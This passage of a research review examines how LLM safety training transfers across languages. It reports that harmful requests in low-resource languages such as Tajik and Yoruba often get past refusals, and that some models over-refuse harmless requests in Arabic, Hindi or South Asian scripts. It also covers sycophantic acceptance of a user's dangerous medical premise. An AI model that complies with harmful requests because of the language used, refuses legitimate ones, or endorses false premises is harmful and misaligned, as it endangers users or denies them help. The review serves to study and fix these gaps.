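| Llama 2 (7B) | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 (8B) | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models improved less, very likely because the researchers adjusted under 2% of their parameters. The text from all six models also became somewhat less fluent.

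To explain the transfer, Li and colleagues looked at the MLP neurons of mGPT. Each neuron $j$ has a vector $k_j$ that determines what it responds to and a vector $v_j$ that it adds to the hidden state $x$:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j \sigma(k_j \cdot x)\, v_j$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function. With English data, they identified 36 neurons, out of 196,608, that promoted toxic words. Several promoted words on one theme in many languages at once, and toxic prompts in other languages activated them too. When the researchers turned these neurons down, the average toxicity score across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. The English preference training had also made them less active in every language.

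The formula may explain why some languages benefited less. A neuron tuned on English responds weakly to a Hindi hidden state that differs from its English counterpart, because $k_j \cdot x$ is smaller. To measure this difference, Li and colleagues tested how often they could find a sentence's English translation by comparing hidden states. Retrieval accuracy correlated with the reduction in toxicity at 0.73, so it accounts for about half of the variation between languages. Romance and Germanic languages gained most, while Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech gained least. Those four also had the least training text in mGPT, which could explain both their poor retrieval and their smaller gains.

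These results are mainly of historical interest, since the models are small and old. Toxicity is also an easier case than refusal, because a model only has to suppress words it is about to write, whereas refusing requires it to identify what the user is asking for. Earlier studies reviewed in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) consistently found weaker refusals in low-resource languages.

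### Similar refusals, different refusal rates

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, measured how far refusals in 14 languages share the same geometry. They machine-translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 languages and computed a refusal direction for each language $\ell$:

$$r_\ell = \text{mean}\left(h_{\text{harmful}}^{\ell}\right) - \text{mean}\left(h_{\text{harmless}}^{\ell}\right)$$

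The directions for different languages were roughly parallel. In Llama 3.1 8B, they were most similar around layer 12. Adding the English direction to the hidden states of Gemma 2 9B stopped the model from answering harmful requests in most of the languages. In Yoruba, it still answered 28% of them, down from 58%.

Parallel directions don't mean that the model refuses equally often in every language. Before computing them, Wang and colleagues discarded any harmful request the model was not inclined to refuse, so the directions describe only what refusals have in common when they happen.

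The refusal rates themselves differed widely. For each language, the researchers gave three models 572 harmful requests, translated the answers into English and had an automated judge decide whether the model had complied. They also measured how well the hidden states separated harmful from harmless requests, using the silhouette score:

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

Here $a$ is a state's average distance to other states in its own group, and $b$ is its average distance to states in the other group. A score near 1 means the groups are far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

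| Language | Llama 3.1 8B: separation | Llama 3.1 8B: compliance | Gemma 2 9B: separation | Gemma 2 9B: compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 1.9% | 0.31 | 0.4% |
| German | 0.22 | 3.5% | 0.29 | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 11.9% | 0.28 | 3.1% |
| Thai | 0.24 | 10.0% | 0.28 | 4.5% |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 82.9% | 0.23 | 56.6% |

Separation was highest in English in every model. Wang and colleagues consider the weaker separation in other languages a key reason why refusals fail, since the harmful requests that the models answered lay between the two groups. Gemma's results fit this explanation perfectly, with compliance rising as separation falls. Llama's don't, because German has the lowest separation of the five languages but almost as little compliance as English, while Yoruba has the second-highest separation and by far the most compliance. The researchers attribute Yoruba's score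 to tightly clustered harmful requests, but that doesn't explain German. One possible reason is that the score counts distance in every direction, including many unrelated to harm.

The measurements also come from the layer where the refusal starts, and Wang and colleagues note that the model has to identify the harm before that point. So the study can't show whether the model fails to refuse harmful Yoruba requests because it doesn't identify the harm, or because it identifies the harm but this doesn't trigger a refusal.

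### Where the shared direction breaks down

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language among the 14. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik (a close relative of Persian written in Cyrillic), and repeated the measurements on Qwen2.5-14B. The last column shows compliance after Ivanova added the English refusal direction to the model's hidden states.

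| Language | Separation | Compliance | With English refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.356 | 4.9% | – |
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 24.7% | 1% |
| Yoruba | 0.085 | 61.5% | – |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 92.0% | 43% |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 87.9% | 41% |

Only Belarusian had a refusal direction close to the English one. The directions for Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba diverged from it, and the Bashkir and Tajik directions had little reliable effect on refusals in any language, including their own. Ivanova concludes that the refusal direction is universal to a degree that depends on how well safety training has reached the language.

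The divergence may be mostly noise, because the model answered 92% of the harmful Tajik requests, leaving few refusals from which to estimate a direction. It doesn't necessarily mean that the model has a separate way of refusing in Tajik. The last column supports this reading. An English signal more than halved compliance in Tajik and Bashkir, so the later layers can produce refusals in these languages when the signal is present. The requests apparently don't generate enough of that signal, so most of the failure occurs before the refusal stage.

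Closeness to a better-resourced language may have helped Belarusian, which shares much of its vocabulary and grammar with Russian. Tajik speakers can largely understand Persian, but that closeness did not help Tajik, perhaps because the two languages use different scripts. The number of speakers is a poor predictor of how well safety training carries over. Yoruba has 47 million native speakers and Belarusian about 5 million.

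Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found even less sharing in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, they computed how much of the English direction the corresponding difference between harmful and safe prompts retained:

$$\text{retained} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}} = \cos(r_{\text{en}}, r_\ell)\, \frac{|r_\ell|}{|r_{\text{en}}|}$$

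| Language | Llama | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 27.3% | −7.4% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 5.8% | 3.7% | 8.6% |
| Hausa | −1.6% | −0.6% | 1.0% |
| Amharic | −7.4% | 2.1% | −1.2% |

A negative figure means that harmful prompts lay slightly further towards the English "safe" side than safe prompts did. Even the best result, Swahili in Llama, is well short of full transfer. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.46 to the English direction, so by the formula it was also only about 59% as long. Swahili retained nothing in Mistral or Qwen, so a finding about Swahili in one model is weak evidence about Swahili in another.

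These figures probably overstate the difference from Wang and colleagues' results. Oppong and colleagues compared all the models at layer 16, while Wang and colleagues chose the layer and position where each model's direction had the most effect on refusals. Oppong and colleagues also deliberately left the models' answers out of the analysis, so a retained share near zero suggests that a refusal is unlikely but doesn't show how often the model would have given a harmful answer.

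### Refusal and over-refusal in released models

The open models above are much smaller than leading commercial ones, whose developers publish test results in release reports called system cards. Anthropic reported results in seven languages for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The table converts these figures into two kinds of error: harmful responses to requests that break Anthropic's rules, and refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects (over-refusals).

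| Language | Harmful responses | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.89% | 0.37% |
| Russian | 0.39% | 0.35% |
| Chinese | 0.36% | 0.56% |
| French | 0.28% | 0.54% |
| Korean | 0.28% | 0.82% |
| Hindi | 0.22% | 1.06% |
| Arabic | 0.13% | 1.09% |

English had the most harmful responses, the opposite of what weak transfer would produce. But the languages with the fewest harmful responses also had the most over-refusals. In Arabic, harmful responses were about a seventh as common as in English, and over-refusals were about three times as common. The model seems to distinguish harmful from harmless requests about equally well in both languages but to be more cautious in Arabic. However, the differences are small in absolute terms, and the card omits margins of error for individual languages. By contrast, the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave harmful responses less often in English than in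 Korean (1.40% of requests versus 2.91%).

All seven languages have plenty of training text, so the results don't extend to Tajik or Yoruba. Anthropic also describes the tests as nearly saturated. It wrote a harder set of 140,000 prompts with less obvious intent and more elaborate justifications, but ran them only in English, even though weak understanding of a language should matter most when requests are subtle.

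Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from September 2026, covers the same seven languages but reports only their average. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation), 94.67% of responses to harmful requests were harmless. If each language had the same number of prompts, that average could result from 85% in one language and about 96.3% in each of the other six. Anthropic attributes most of the decline from its previous model to questions about illegal substances and says it grades this test conservatively, so the lower score may be unrelated to language.

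Independent tests show more variation. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages with more than 1.2 billion speakers in total. The safety judgments agreed across languages for only 12.8% of prompts. Some models refused harmless prompts in low-resource scripts or were too quick to treat political subjects as unsafe, while others failed to flag unsafe text.

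The agreement figure may make the inconsistency look worse than it is if it requires all 12 languages to match. If a model's judgment in each language independently matched its usual one 84% of the time, all 12 would match only $0.84^{12} \approx 12\%$ of the time. That would still be a serious problem for users, because roughly one judgment in six would depend on the language they wrote in.

Compliance rates are also harder to interpret in languages that a model writes badly. Ivanova's study defines compliance as the share of responses that are not refusals, so a garbled answer in Bashkir could count as compliance even if nobody could use it. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* cites evidence that models follow instructions less reliably in lower-resource languages. A high compliance rate therefore shows that the model often failed to refuse, but the harm depends on whether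 its answers are usable.

### Harms missing from English data

Most of the refusal tests above use prompts translated from English, so they miss much of what people elsewhere consider harmful. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026) introduces a safety dataset in Albanian and argues that the categories of harm and the words for them vary between cultures.

Oppong and colleagues tested the effect of local wording. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful prompts, then rewrote them to fit the local culture while keeping the harmful intent. In Hausa and Twi, the rewritten prompts retained less of the English refusal direction than the literal translations did in all three models, but the difference was only about 1 to 3 percentage points, compared with the 90 points or more lost in switching from English. Amharic and Swahili showed no consistent effect. Local wording therefore doesn't seem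 to be the main problem for these models, although the literal translations retained so little of the refusal direction that there was little left to lose.

The researchers also found cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996 between the directions for literal and rewritten prompts, which they took as a sign that the model represents the two similarly. But their method makes a high value likely, because they calculated both directions by subtracting the average for the same safe prompts. If the harmful prompts differ from the safe ones in length or subject, both directions will contain that difference and look alike, even if the model misses the harm in one version.

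Better transfer from English would not help with harms that the English training data doesn't cover. Suppose a user in India asks for a joke that depends on a demeaning stereotype about one caste. The model may interpret every word correctly and have a good representation of the caste, but nothing in its safety training links that stereotype to a refusal. The rewritten prompts would not reveal this gap, because they began as English examples of harm. Finding such cases requires people who know the culture to write prompts from scratch.

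The multilingual toxicity benchmark that Li and colleagues used includes prompts meant to elicit culture-specific insults. They did not analyse these prompts separately, so the large average reductions in toxicity may hide smaller ones for local insults. A model can also be too cautious for a particular country. A political question that is sensitive in one country may be routine in another, and a model trained to avoid it will refuse people who have good reason to ask.

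### Which remedies work?

Researchers have tested remedies on different models, languages and kinds of harm, so their effects can't be ranked directly, but several of the measured effects are large.

| Remedy | Test | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training in English only | Toxic text, six older models, 17 languages | Toxic results fell by 59–92% |
| Adding the English refusal direction | Harmful requests, Qwen2.5-14B | Compliance fell from 24.7% to 1% in Belarusian and from 92% to 43% in Tajik |
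| Safety instructions in the system prompt | Harmful requests, Claude Fable 5.1, seven languages | Harmful responses fell from 5.33% to 0.47% |

Adding a refusal direction to every conversation would probably also make a model refuse harmless requests, so it is more useful as an experiment than as a safeguard. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, the system prompt also slightly increased refusals of harmless requests, from 0% to 0.34%. The prompt is much cheaper than retraining, but a model can apply its instructions only if it understands the request, and the average for seven well-resourced languages doesn't show how well the prompt works in Bashkir.

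**Training on safety data in more languages** addresses the problem most directly. Developers usually translate English examples because few exist in other languages. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) translated 802 harmful English requests with safe responses into languages such as Chinese, Bengali and Thai. The researchers then trained on the pairs so that each translated request would activate the same neurons as the English original. This method treats English as the standard that the other languages have to match.

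*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) describes reward-gap optimisation, which uses English as a standard in another way. Preference training gives a safe response a higher reward than a harmful one, and this method makes the gap between those rewards more similar across languages. In a hypothetical case where the gap is 5 points in English and 1 in Swahili, training is meant to widen the Swahili gap.

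*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) gives the most direct comparison. The researchers traced the connections across layers that safe behaviour depends on in each language, and found that high-resource and other languages shared a small but influential set. Languages with more of these shared connections were safer to begin with. The researchers then trained mainly these connections on translated pairs, with a high-resource language as the anchor. On both models they tested, this led to fewer harmful responses on average than standard preference optimisation or other methods of aligning languages. The method changes both the training target and the parts of the network it trains, so its advantage may not come from the anchor.

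Any method that copies English behaviour also copies its gaps. If the English model doesn't recognise a joke about caste as harmful, a Hindi model that matches it perfectly won't either. Anchoring to English suits harms such as weapons, where the correct response doesn't depend on the language, but other harms need local training examples.

**Translating into English before filtering** needs no new training for the model. Its weakness, as *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* points out, is that translation can alter or lose the harmful meaning. How much this matters depends on how bad the alternative is. If $t$ is the share of harmful requests whose meaning survives translation, and $f_{\text{en}}$ and $f_\ell$ are the refusal rates in English and in the original language, translating first catches more when

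$$t > \frac{f_\ell}{f_{\text{en}}}$$

This assumes that the model refuses a well-translated request as often as an English one.

| Model and language | Refusal rate in the language | Refusal rate in English | Translation must preserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, Tajik | 8.0% | 95.1% | 8% of harmful requests |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Yoruba | 38.5% | 95.1% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Belarusian | 75.3% | 95.1% | 79% |
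| Gemma 2 9B, Korean | 92.1% | 99.6% | 92% |

Even a poor translator would help in Tajik, but in Korean, one that lost the harmful meaning of one request in ten would make things worse. Checking both the original and the translation avoids this problem because either can trigger a refusal, but it also makes the filter more likely to refuse harmless requests. Checking the translation, alone or with the original, will not help much with coded insults that look harmless once translated.

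### Honesty, character and harmful training

Refusal is only one part of safe behaviour, and there is far less evidence on whether the rest transfers. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) criticises existing multilingual benchmarks for treating safety as a choice between refusing and complying, which misses cases where a model accepts a user's dangerous premise. For example, a user might write in Hausa that a herbal tea has replaced their insulin and ask how long to brew it. Brewing instructions are harmless, so a refusal test would not flag them, but a model that gives them without challenging the premise has endorsed a potentially fatal mistake.

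To respond safely here, the model must detect the false premise and contradict the user. Honesty training in English could carry over if it changed a concept of misleading someone that is shared across languages. It could fail if it taught English phrases of disagreement that have no natural equivalent in Hausa, or if the model has learned too little medical Hausa to detect the mistake. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask the model in Hausa whether the tea can replace insulin. If it answers no but still gives brewing instructions in response to the original request, it has the knowledge and the honesty training has failed to transfer.

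Evidence on character training is also indirect. Yoo and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B's assistant direction differs greatly between English and Swahili, but they did not test whether a character trained in one language carries over to another.

Alignment training often fails to generalise even within a language. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about well-behaved AI systems or on documents about badly behaved ones led to similar alignment scores in realistic chat and agent tests. A developer who finds worse behaviour in Swahili therefore shouldn't assume that language is the cause, because the Swahili test may also involve an unfamiliar situation. Running the same test in English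 would show how much of the drop comes from the situation alone.

Harmful changes may spread between languages through the same mechanism as helpful ones. When Li and colleagues strengthened four of mGPT's toxicity neurons, the model continued harmless openings such as "I want to" with obscene text in English, Chinese, French and Spanish. The experiment directly altered an old model that had no safety training, so it is only weak evidence about fine-tuning a modern one. But it gives developers a reason to retest every supported language after fine-tuning in any of them, since a customer who trains a model on bad Spanish data could also make it less safe in English.
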